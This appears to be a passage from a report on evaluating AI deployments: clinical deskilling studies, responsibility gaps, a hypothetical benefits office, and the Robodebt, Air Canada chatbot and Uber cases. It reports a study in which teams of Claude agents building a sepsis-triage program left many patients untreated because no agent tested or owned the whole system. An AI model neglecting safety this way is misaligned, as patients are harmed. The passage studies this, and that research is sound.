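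The interval allows only for chance, and most of the objections concern other things that changed at the same time. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the clinics performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Doctors with three-quarters more work may have been tired or rushed, and would then have found fewer adenomas even if AI had not been introduced. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Those times would have helped to settle the matter, since hurried doctors inspect for less time.

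The patients had changed too. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should have raised detection, because men have more of them. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both changes, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination. Zhou thinks some distortion probably remains.

Another objection is that the more serious findings did not decline. Doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per examination in both periods, and cancer in six patients before and eight after. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but that difference could be due to chance. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, find these results hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The results are reassuring for patients, but advanced adenomas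 and cancers are so rare that 1,443 examinations could easily fail to reveal a modest decline, and doctors who had become less attentive might miss small growths first.

Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests the doctors may have changed their habits instead. If AI did cause the fall, this seems the most plausible explanation. Zhou mentions an earlier study in which doctors' eyes travelled less far across the screen when AI was marking growths, and a doctor might keep that habit on a day without AI. The difference doesn't help a patient examined that day, but it matters to the clinic because a reminder to search the whole screen may correct a habit, while a lost skill takes practice to recover.

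The Hospitalist reports that the researchers were surprised that detection rates fell more in clinics that had started with higher rates. They took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are affected. It could equally be chance, since a clinic that does unusually well in one period tends to be closer to average in the next. The study's most basic weakness is that it had no comparison group of similar clinics that went without AI over the same six months, which would have made most of these objections much easier to answer.

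### Later studies of colonoscopy

Two later studies in the journal Endoscopy found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) describes a Japanese centre that put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. The researchers analysed 4,712 examinations, matching patients examined with and without AI so that the two groups were similar. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates improved, and those who had started with low rates stayed about the same.

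An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result but noted that it came from one centre, that the research team included developers of the AI system and that no beginners took part. It also said the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, which is misleading because all 19 doctors were very experienced.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the journal, points out that doctors in the Japanese data also found significantly more large adenomas without AI than with it, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. The researchers had not assigned patients at random, and the finding concerns how well people work with the system rather than whether they can manage without it. Still, it shows why a clinic should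 not judge skill by a single detection rate, since AI may raise that rate by helping doctors find more of the growths that matter least.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a proper withdrawal test. Mori also worked on the Polish study. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp, or growth, of five millimetres or more.

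| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did better with AI. Once it was removed, they seemed to keep part of the gain, but their later patients were older and less likely to have inflammatory bowel disease. After adjusting for such differences, Pedersen and colleagues found that these doctors did no better or worse than before they had AI. The experienced doctors' performance did not change significantly at any stage.

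This is good evidence against a large, general loss of skill, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. For the experienced doctors, the interval around the final detection rate runs from about 23% to 31%, so a fall of five points is still possible. AI had not improved their detection, which may mean they mostly ignored it and so were little affected when it was removed. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations after the removal. The others gained experience during the roughly two years they spent in the study, which could have hidden some loss of skill. As in Poland and Japan, no group of doctors worked without AI throughout.

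Beginners may even benefit from training with AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI went on to do better on the usual quality measures than conventionally trained colleagues, though only six doctors took part.

Together, the colonoscopy studies make a rapid loss of skill look less likely than the Polish result first suggested. They also measure slightly different things, because the Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors stopped using it completely. People may be more careful when they know they will be without AI for months than when it is off for a day. The Polish study is therefore more relevant to a clinic whose system fails occasionally, and the Norwegian study to one that is thinking of cancelling its contract.

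### A year in radiation oncology

Detection rates exist because clinics were already counting adenomas. Many jobs have no such figure, so evaluators have to learn from the people who do the work whether their skills are fading. Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues did this for a year at an American hospital group with a new AI system for planning radiation treatment (*From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, 2026). The system proposes how to direct the dose at a tumour while sparing healthy tissue, and specialists review and adjust the plan.

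The system was a success by the hospital's own measures. Planning was 15% faster, plans were slightly better and staff felt more confident. One administrator called the numbers "gold." Some specialists were less comfortable. One doctor told the researchers, "My intuition is rusting," and explained that poor plans now set off an inner alarm less often than before.

The study's 42 participants were doctors, physicists, administrators and dosimetrists (the specialists who work out the details of each plan). The researchers held 24 interviews in three rounds, at two to three months, five to seven months and ten to eleven months. They also ran five workshops and held 52 think-aloud sessions with people using the system on the job.

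The complaints changed, so the timing of the interviews mattered. In the early months people spoke of vague unease, and interviewing them only then would have suggested that the system was popular, with a few doubters. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand.

The think-aloud sessions revealed changes that people had not thought to report. One dosimetrist had normally made three or four candidate plans by hand. A researcher noticed that she now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's version, remarking that it looked good enough. When the researchers raised this in an interview, she said she might be skipping some of her usual tinkering. No error had occurred and the plans remained acceptable, so the change would not have appeared in any quality report, and an evaluator who did not know her earlier routine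 would have missed it.

Ehsan and colleagues also asked a couple of dosimetrists to make a plan without AI during a workshop. They managed, but it took them longer than it used to, and they found it uncomfortable. The exercise was informal, and the study does not report timings from before the system was introduced. People can be badly wrong about their own speed, as the developers in METR's study were, and specialists who fear for their profession may be quick to notice signs of decline. The study is strong evidence that experienced people worked differently and worried about it, but it only weakly indicates how much ability they lost.

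When staff raised these concerns, the researchers added a panel to the system that showed who had done what on similar cases, when and why. A doctor could see, for example, that a colleague had rejected the AI's plan because a patient's visa limited the length of treatment, information the AI had no access to. Only clinicians could see these records, and the hospital kept them separate from performance reviews.

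Participants said the panel made them less inclined to accept the AI's plan automatically. Seeing colleagues overrule it reminded them that their own quick approvals might be a sign of slipping attention, and some said it sharpened their manual skills. The researchers did not test those skills before and after, and every account comes from people who had asked for help or had helped to design the panel. They also say that the panel did not solve the whole problem.

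A few specialists had found their own remedies. One made at least one plan a week without the AI. Another ran a weekly bet in which the team predicted the AI's output before running it, and the closest guess won a free coffee. Making predictions would work well at the benefits office. Caseworkers could take a minute to write down the award they expect before opening a draft, without anyone switching the system off. The gap between their guesses and the correct figures would show, month by month, whether their judgement was getting worse.

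### When a lost skill no longer matters

A withdrawal test can show that people have lost a skill, but not whether the loss matters. Many such losses have turned out to be harmless. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. They also cite a review of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, in which those who used everyday technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment, although healthier people may be more likely to use it. Habitual users of satellite navigation did have a steeper decline in spatial memory over three years, but most drivers would probably accept that in exchange for not getting lost.

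Margondai and colleagues give one reason generative AI might differ from a calculator. A calculator does the arithmetic but leaves the person to decide what to calculate, whereas a chatbot can also take over the reasoning. They call this a hypothesis with limited support so far. Liu and colleagues add that some skills are worth keeping because others depend on them. Software can do fractions for anyone, but a child who never understands them will struggle with algebra.

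According to Margondai and colleagues, pilots who rely on automation largely keep their manual flying skills but get worse at keeping track of the situation, working out what has failed and deciding what to do next. These are the abilities they need most when the automation goes wrong.

The same reasoning applies to the benefits office, whose caseworkers can safely forget how to phrase a polite opening paragraph. They can probably let their arithmetic slip too, because they can catch mistakes with a calculator. But they need to know which rule applies to a lodger or an adult son to recognise a wrong draft, and if they forget, a claimant may be the first to discover the error. The office can do without this knowledge only if it has a substitute, such as a check that doesn't rely on the same software, or a neighbouring office whose staff still know the rules and have time to help. It would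 need to test that substitute too, since a neighbouring office that leases the same system may have lost the same knowledge.

Maintaining the skill need not take much time. If each caseworker wrote two letters a week without a draft, choosing claims that involve difficult rules, the ten letters would take about an hour longer in total at the average rate, or perhaps two if the claims were hard. That would use 5% to 10% of the 20 hours the system saves. None of the studies here establishes how much practice is enough, so the office would have to repeat its ten-file test each year and adjust the number of letters based on the results.

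## Establishing who is responsible for each decision

A caseworker who still knows the housing rules may recognise that a draft letter is wrong but be unable to correct it, because only a supervisor can restart a payment or because forty other letters are waiting. An evaluator therefore has to find out how the organisation divides knowledge, authority and duties among its staff.

Few ready-made measures help with this. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collects 791 measures of how well AI systems keep to ethical principles, drawn from 257 computing papers. Some 57% assess the model and 43% its output, with some overlap. Responsibility is one of seven principles that together account for only about a tenth of the measures. Researchers may have proposed more since the review stopped collecting papers in early 2024, but testing the drafts alone could not show who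 at the benefits office is allowed to overrule them. The philosophical work on responsibility is more useful because it suggests what to ask people.

### Why nobody answers, or the wrong person does

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-authored, applies her argument to machine learning. It starts from the idea that someone is to blame for a harm if their faulty action caused it, and that an accountable person steps forward to answer for it. Nissenbaum feared that people would increasingly fail to step forward, sometimes to avoid blame and sometimes because they could not tell whose fault it was.

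The problem of many hands is the best known of Nissenbaum's four barriers to accountability. Suppose a letter from the benefits office wrongly stops a family's award. An engineer at the software company decided how the system reads payslips, a clerk scanned the family's payslip badly, a manager allowed three minutes for checking, and a caseworker sent the letter. Because all four contributed to the error, each can truthfully say that someone else was partly responsible.

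Three other barriers make it harder to establish who is responsible. People may treat bugs as unavoidable and therefore nobody's fault. They may blame the computer, as when the telephone team tells the family that "the system stopped your award". A software company may also own a product but deny liability for it in the licence terms.

Cooper and colleagues combine this with the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship in which one party has to explain and justify its conduct to a "forum", which can ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose consequences. An organisation must therefore decide who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. The accountable person need not have caused the harm. An organisation may choose them for their seniority, their ability to explain what happened or their means to pay.

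*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) attributes the problem to machines that learn. It argues that people can fairly be held responsible only if they know the relevant facts and have control over what they do. Most analyses share these conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*. With ordinary machines, the operating instructions pass control from the maker to the user. Someone who burns their house down with a candle is responsible, because everybody knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

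A machine that changes its own rules while it runs fits neither case. Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making them miss an important meeting. Nobody programmed the lift to do this, and its maker could not have predicted it. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which is unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap.

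Matthias rejects the obvious remedy of having an expert check every result. In a footnote about a program for diagnosing lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist, he argues that if every machine could have an expert to check it, nobody would need the machine. This is too sweeping, since checking can be quicker than doing the work, but it is a reason to question an office's claim that its staff check everything.

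In other cases the wrong person takes the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human operator can absorb blame and so protect the technological system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve had jammed open, and cooling water was draining away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps.

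Plant managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident, and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Yet within two weeks of the accident, a front-page headline blamed it mainly on human error. Even the presidential commission, which found "systemic" problems, wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that they had much less control than the blame implied. Elish picked famous accidents to illustrate the idea, so the essay can't show how often people are blamed in this way.

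Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the phrase "responsibility gap" covers at least four problems:

- In a culpability gap, something goes wrong that people ought to have avoided, but everyone involved has a legitimate excuse.
- In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain their own decisions to each other, like a doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis.
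- In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body.
- In an active responsibility gap, the people who build or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

Fixing one of these gaps can leave the others in place. If the benefits office promptly compensates every family whose award it wrongly stops, but can't tell them why it happened, it still has a public accountability gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci trace this gap partly to a shift of power within public bodies. Case managers who met citizens used to have considerable discretion. Much of it now belongs to programmers and data analysts, often at private companies, whose work the public rarely sees. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of contractors who could not or would not explain mistakes in the welfare systems of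 some American states.

### Whether the technology is at fault

Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, replies that Matthias treats two decisions as one. People can decide to use a machine that nobody can fully predict without also agreeing that nobody will answer for it. Under strict liability, for example, a company pays for some kinds of harm whether or not it could have prevented them. Engineers can likewise be answerable for their products as part of being engineers. People create such arrangements through laws, job descriptions and shared expectations, and can change them. Johnson concludes that whether a gap arises "depends on human choices not technological complexity".

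Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree in part, since bureaucracies let individuals escape blame long before computers existed. But they think opaque systems worsen the problem by making it harder to show that anyone intended, foresaw or controlled the result. They also discuss a more relaxed view from Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who point out that a bridge may collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and that society accepts this. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that engineers have settled standards of reasonable care for bridges, but people still dispute whether anyone can set such standards for AI.

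Johnson's reply seems right about who has to answer, but it is less convincing about whether that person will be able to give a useful answer. An office can close Matthias's responsibility gap by naming a responsible person in its procedures. But if that person lacks the facts, power or time to prevent mistakes, the office has created a moral crumple zone instead.

Johnson's argument is still the best place for an evaluator to start. The software didn't force the manager to allow three minutes a letter, or to sign a contract that gives the office no access to the reasons for the system's drafts. But some of the opacity may come from the software itself. If even the software company can't say why a draft applied a particular rule, changing people's duties won't produce an explanation, and a caseworker will have to work out the award again to give the family a reason.

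### Drawing up the map

The evaluator first lists the decision points, meaning every place where a different choice would have changed the outcome for the claimant. The evaluator can find these by following one letter from the arrival of the claim to the end of a complaint. The list should include decisions that staff make only once, such as how many minutes to allow for checking, and decisions that people make without noticing, such as leaving the system on after a run of mistakes.

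For each decision point, the evaluator asks five questions:

1. Who can see the relevant facts?
2. Who may overrule the system?
3. Who has time to do so?
4. Who must explain the result to the person affected?
5. Who would take the blame if it were wrong?

The answers should name a person or a post. "The team" is not an answer, and neither is "the system". Part of the map for the benefits office might look like this:

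| Decision point | Sees the facts | May overrule | Has time | Must explain | Would take the blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which claims get a draft | Manager | Manager | Manager | Manager | Manager |
| Approving a letter | Caseworker | Caseworker | Nobody | Telephone team | Caseworker |
| Restoring a wrongly stopped award | Caseworker | Supervisor | Supervisor | Telephone team | Caseworker |
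| Stopping the system from misapplying a rule | Software company | Manager | Manager | Nobody | Caseworker |

A decision has an accountability gap when no single person can see its results, change it and answer for it. The manager who chooses which claims get a draft can do all three, even if they choose badly. When the system misapplies a rule, the software company knows what changed in the last update, and the manager could switch the system off but doesn't know there is a reason to. The caseworker gets the blame, despite not knowing about the change and being unable to switch the system off.

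It isn't always a problem if the evaluator is given different names. The telephone team can explain an award if the caseworker has recorded the reasons and the team can read them. The evaluator should therefore ask what information passes between the people named, and how quickly. If the telephone team has to leave a message and wait two days for a reply, a family whose rent is due tomorrow won't get an explanation in time.

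### What a signature shows

A common response to a gap is to point out that a caseworker signs every letter. Comparing a draft with the claim file takes 12 minutes. The other three minutes of a full check go on looking up the rule and redoing the sum. Caseworkers have only three minutes a letter for everything:

*needed: 200 letters × 12 minutes = 40 hours a week*

*available: 200 letters × 3 minutes = 10 hours a week*

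In ten hours, the caseworkers could compare 50 letters with their files, or glance at all 200. If they picked the 50 at random, they would find, on average, two of the week's eight wrong drafts. A caseworker's signature on a letter therefore shows only that they sent it, not that they reviewed it.

The 12 minutes is an average, and a simple renewal may take only two or three. The evaluator should look at the system's log to see how often caseworkers open the file before approving a draft, and for how long. They may be checking renewals properly and skipping the difficult claims, which would be worse than the average suggests.

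The drafts save 30 hours of writing a week, so 40 hours of checking would leave the office ten hours worse off. Finding the missing 30 hours for checking would therefore remove the reason for leasing the system. Matthias's footnote exaggerates in general but describes this office fairly well. The manager can have either the time saving or a real review of every letter, but the signature makes it look as though the office has both.

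Other people then rely on the signature. The supervisor counts a signed letter as checked, the software company can say that its customer reviews every draft, and the claimant assumes somebody has looked at their case.

Heads of department routinely sign for work they have not checked, and there is nothing dishonest about that. They are accepting responsibility for the work, and they usually control the staffing that determines how well others do it. The caseworker's signature appears to mean that they have checked the work themselves, but they have no say over the three minutes. An evaluator should ask the manager which meaning the office intends, and then ask the caseworkers what they think they are signing.

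### Asking everyone about the same incident

When an evaluator asks people about their duties in general, they give vague, mostly correct answers. They have to be more definite when asked about an invented incident. For example, the system might mistake an adult son's wages for the claimant's and draft a letter stopping the award, which a caseworker approves. The family phones at four o'clock on a Friday, with rent due on Monday.

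The evaluator describes a case in which a mistake has stopped a family's payment. Two caseworkers, a member of the telephone team, the supervisor, the manager and the software company's support engineer each discuss it with the evaluator separately, before they can compare notes. The evaluator asks each of them what they would do first, who could restore the payment that day, who could find out why it stopped, who would ring the family back, and who would check whether the same mistake had affected other families. The evaluator then compares their answers with the job descriptions, the office procedures and the contract.

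The procedures allow caseworkers to change any draft, but both caseworkers say they would ask the supervisor first, because the last person who rejected a batch had to account for the delay. The contract requires the software company to respond to faults within ten working days, but the engineer would not log a misread payslip as a fault, because the software ran normally. Nobody mentions the other families. The supervisor thinks only the manager can approve an emergency payment, while the manager thinks the supervisor can.

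So the family would probably go without money over the weekend, although every document gives somebody a relevant duty. The evaluator should read the contract especially closely, checking how it defines a fault, who may see the system's logs, who can reverse an update and who pays for correcting letters. How a court would interpret those terms is a separate question.

When people describe a different arrangement from the one in the documents, theirs may work better. Caseworkers might know an engineer who corrects misread payslips within the hour, faster than anything the contract provides. But the office would lose that help when the engineer changed jobs, so the map should record it as a favour, not a duty. Tracing two or three real complaints through the office would also help, because people asked about an invented incident tend to describe themselves acting more bravely and efficiently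 than they would in a real one.

### Relying on a human reviewer

Many organisations and governments treat a human reviewer as the main safeguard. Green (2022) argues that relying on one does more harm than good for government algorithms, because policies that require human oversight give agencies a false sense of security when they adopt an algorithm and let both agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the harm it does. In the benefits office, for example, the software company could point to the caseworker's review, and the office could point to the signature.

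Green, who teaches at the University of Michigan's Ford School, told the Financial Times that overseers have many cases and a tight schedule (Ford School, 2025). A commentary in FedScoop, which covers technology in the US government, notes that a reviewer can also satisfy a formal requirement for human involvement without having the information, expertise or institutional support to challenge the system.

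Green would make institutions, rather than individual reviewers, the main check. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. It could adopt the algorithm only if a democratic public review then approved the justification. The benefits office could gather the evidence by planting errors in drafts and counting how many the caseworkers catch in three minutes. The public review is harder to picture in a small office. Few residents would turn up to discuss letter-writing software, and a hurried committee could approve the justification as casually as caseworkers approve drafts.

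*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) provides later evidence on people in this position, from interviews of about an hour and a half each with 16 American workers at their workplaces. Six were doctors who used AI systems that suggested diagnoses or flagged abnormalities, but who made the final decision and answered for it. Five worked in banks where a system approved or refused loans and they told customers the result. One banker said of refused customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Another had seen two people in very similar situations get different answers, and could only apologise.

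Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed medical bills or natural disasters. They thought the system had not properly accounted for these circumstances, but it gave them little opportunity to add the information or change the result. Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority asymmetry, in which workers answer for outcomes that the AI now has the authority to decide.

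The other five worked with systems that assigned shifts, recommended candidates or otherwise directed work. Some were formally free to disagree with the system, but doing so had drawbacks. A recruiting director said that once the AI's recommendation had appeared, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". An evaluator should therefore ask to see the last few recommendations that somebody rejected, and find out what happened to that person. If there are none, staff may be unable to overrule the system in practice, even if they have the formal right to.

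Lee and colleagues did not measure how many errors anyone caught, so their study can't show that human oversight fails. It also compares doctors with bankers, who differ in many ways besides their authority over a computer. But the study does support Green's suspicion that an organisation can keep a person in the process without giving them much power. The doctors are a counterexample, because overruling the system was a normal part of their job. The radiation specialists who rejected an AI's plan because of a patient's visa were in a similar position, since they knew about the visa and had the authority to act on it. Green's argument is strongest where reviewers lack such knowledge and authority, and weakest where an organisation can show that its reviewers regularly change the outcome.

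### When AI agents share the work

A decision may also pass through several AI agents before any person sees it. If the software company replaced its drafting system with a team of agents, where one reads the file, another chooses the rule, a third calculates the award and a fourth writes the letter, the problem of many hands would arise inside the software.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether teams of agents act as safely as a single agent running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, with treatment costing $4,000 and discharge $500. The two goals conflict. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27:

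*(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 a patient*

The agents had to choose between safety and cost. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, typically running each arrangement about 30 times for each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A supplier that has tested only a single agent therefore can't predict how a team will behave.

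Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. They had another model read the transcripts and mark whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that patients would go untreated, and tried to fix it. Agents in teams often kept to their own part of the program. This is sensible for a coder with a narrow assignment, but it leaves nobody looking at the whole program. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Once the researchers allowed for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference fell to four points. The same adjustment explained only 16% of the difference on the recommender, and even that could be chance. The researchers observed these behaviours without controlling them, so they cannot be sure that the behaviours caused the difference.

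Safety did not reliably improve when agents reviewed each other's work, when they had a group chat, or when every coder was told that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, helped more. On the sepsis task, this raised the average safety score by 26 points, or by 32 when the project manager also wrote a safety document. The document seemed to work differently, by making agents more cautious without making them test more often.

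The lead alone made almost no difference on the recommender, or for one of the models on the sepsis task. With the document added, the recommender teams closed about nine points of their 12-point gap with single agents. A version of this was also tested on consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. With an older model that had shown a clear gap, a team with an independent ethics lead produced more ethical proposals than a single agent did.

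The study is weak evidence about people because it covers only Claude models, which do not worry about their jobs or their colleagues' opinions. It still gives reason to distrust a procedure in which "everyone is responsible for safety", a phrase many workplaces also use. If the benefits office's supplier uses a team of agents, the evaluator should add each handover between them to the map and ask which agent checks the finished letter against the file. The last two columns still need a person's name, because an agent may correct a draft but cannot take a complaint from the family or pay them what they are owed.

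## What courts, inquiries and the law say about responsibility

A responsibility map records who could act if something went wrong. After harm occurs, an investigator can find out who did act from sworn testimony, logs, contracts, and messages people wrote before they knew the outcome. This evidence is hard to get while a system is running normally.

If the family whose award the benefits office wrongly stopped has now lost its home, the evaluator's most urgent job is to make sure nobody deletes the claim file, the draft, the letter as sent or the log of who opened what. The software company should also keep the version that was running at the time, since an update may replace it before the complaint arrives.

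The evaluator then draws up a timeline of when each event happened and when each person learned of it. An engineer might have noticed on 3 March that the system was misreading wages. If the letter went out on 12 March and the manager heard about the fault on 20 March, the software company could have prevented the harm but the manager could not. The contract may explain the delay, for instance by giving the company ten working days to report a fault.

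It is best for the evaluator to read the documents before interviewing anyone, but to show them to people only after they have given their own account, because they may otherwise fit their memories to the file. The evaluator can then ask what each person could have done with what they knew at the time.

### Robodebt: what the Ombudsman was told

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme, begun in 2015, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It used data matching and division, not machine learning. The tax office knew what employers had paid each person over a period, often a whole year. The Department of Human Services spread that sum evenly over the fortnights in the period and compared the result with what the person had declared. By law, however, benefits depended on what people actually earned in each fortnight.

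Someone might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job, claim benefits for the other half and truthfully declare no income:

*average: (13 × $1,000 + 13 × $0) ÷ 26 = $500 a fortnight*

The system would then treat this person as having hidden $500 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, and could demand money from someone who owed nothing.

The scheme succeeded on volume but failed financially. Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 cases a year by hand, and from September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notices a week. The government expected the package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme. Instead, it refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. These figures come from the overview by the Royal Commission into the scheme, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints.

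Recipients did most of the work of contesting the debts. They had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Officials left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to handle enquiries. Free legal services helped people challenge their debts, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended that the government consider the value of this work when funding those services.

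Robodebt is also a rare case of a system that was investigated both while it was running and afterwards. In early 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme and asked officials whether it was legal. They provided legal advice from 2014 that had questioned averaging, but said the department had since changed the process to meet the lawyers' concerns. In April the Ombudsman reported that the system's rules matched the law, and ministers cited the report for years as proof that the scheme was sound.

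The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that the officials' explanation was untrue. It could compel people to produce documents, and it received more than 958,000. One of these, a briefing that ministers received in February 2015, said the scheme would need a change in the law. By 3 March, a draft of the proposal for Cabinet said that it needed no legislation and did not mention averaging. Each document looks routine alone, but together they show that the warning disappeared within three weeks. A summary of the Commission's report says the report quotes emails and briefs at length because direct evidence of what happened was so scarce.

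An evaluator who interviews only senior managers is in much the same position as the Ombudsman. Frontline staff might have given a more accurate picture. The Canberra Times reports that several told the Commission their concerns had not been taken seriously. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that, at the planning stage, an assistant director was also uneasy that the proposal was going ahead untested.

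Recipients took the blame first, as ministers spoke of recovering taxpayers' money from the undeserving. Officials came under scrutiny much later. *Calls for ‘blinkered’ robodebt officials to face music* (Wong, 2024) reports that the public service regulator found 12 of them had broken its code of conduct a total of 97 times. The Royal Commission referred six people, including a former prime minister, to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission. The commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them, both senior officials, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading another department in 2015 and one by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct.

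The investigating body did not refer either official to prosecutors, because key admissions they made to it are not admissible in a criminal trial. Investigators can learn a lot by compelling people to answer, but may not be able to use those answers to convict anyone.

Taxpayers bore most of the financial cost. By 2023 it included A$971 million spent by government agencies and A$112 million in compensation, and more than half of those compensated received less than A$300, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The Commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

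### Air Canada: a screenshot and a missing contract

The dispute over Air Canada's chatbot was much smaller, and one customer did nearly all the work. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. A linked page on the same website said that customers could not apply after travelling. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied for the reduction and was refused.

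Rivers (2024) decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* for a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. The decision mentions no performance target for the airline's chatbot. The chatbot gave incorrect information, but the conversation would have counted as a success if the measure had been the number of questions answered.

Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. In an email, an Air Canada representative had admitted that the answer contained "misleading words" and said the company had noted the problem. The airline argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answers. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one page against another.

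The airline's failure to produce evidence also counted against it. It relied on its contract terms but never supplied them, so that defence failed. It also offered no evidence of the bereavement fare, and Rivers inferred that any such evidence would not have helped the airline. An evaluator lacks a court's power to draw such inferences, but can at least report that a supplier made a claim and declined to show the document supporting it.

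Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. The damages appear to be C$20 too low because the decision contains two addition errors. By its own itemised figures, the two tickets cost C$1,640.36 and should have cost C$969.48, a difference of C$670.88. Moffatt spent fifteen months on the matter without a lawyer and received nothing for the time. Nobody tried to blame the employee who had answered Moffatt's telephone call about the fare.

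### Uber: what the logs settled and what they didn't

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. She told investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash and that her personal phone was in her purse.

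The records contradicted her. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the tablet had logged no interaction at that time, and that her video-streaming account had been playing a television show throughout the trip. A camera in the car showed her looking down for nearly a third of the journey, including most of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

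But the streaming logs could not show where she was looking. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers later said that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was looking at Uber's messaging program on a work phone on her knee. The prosecutor Polk (2019) warned that video of the collision probably did not accurately show what had happened, and asked for an expert to analyse it. NTSB investigators who visited the road at night found that the streetlights lit it well enough for a driver to see someone crossing.

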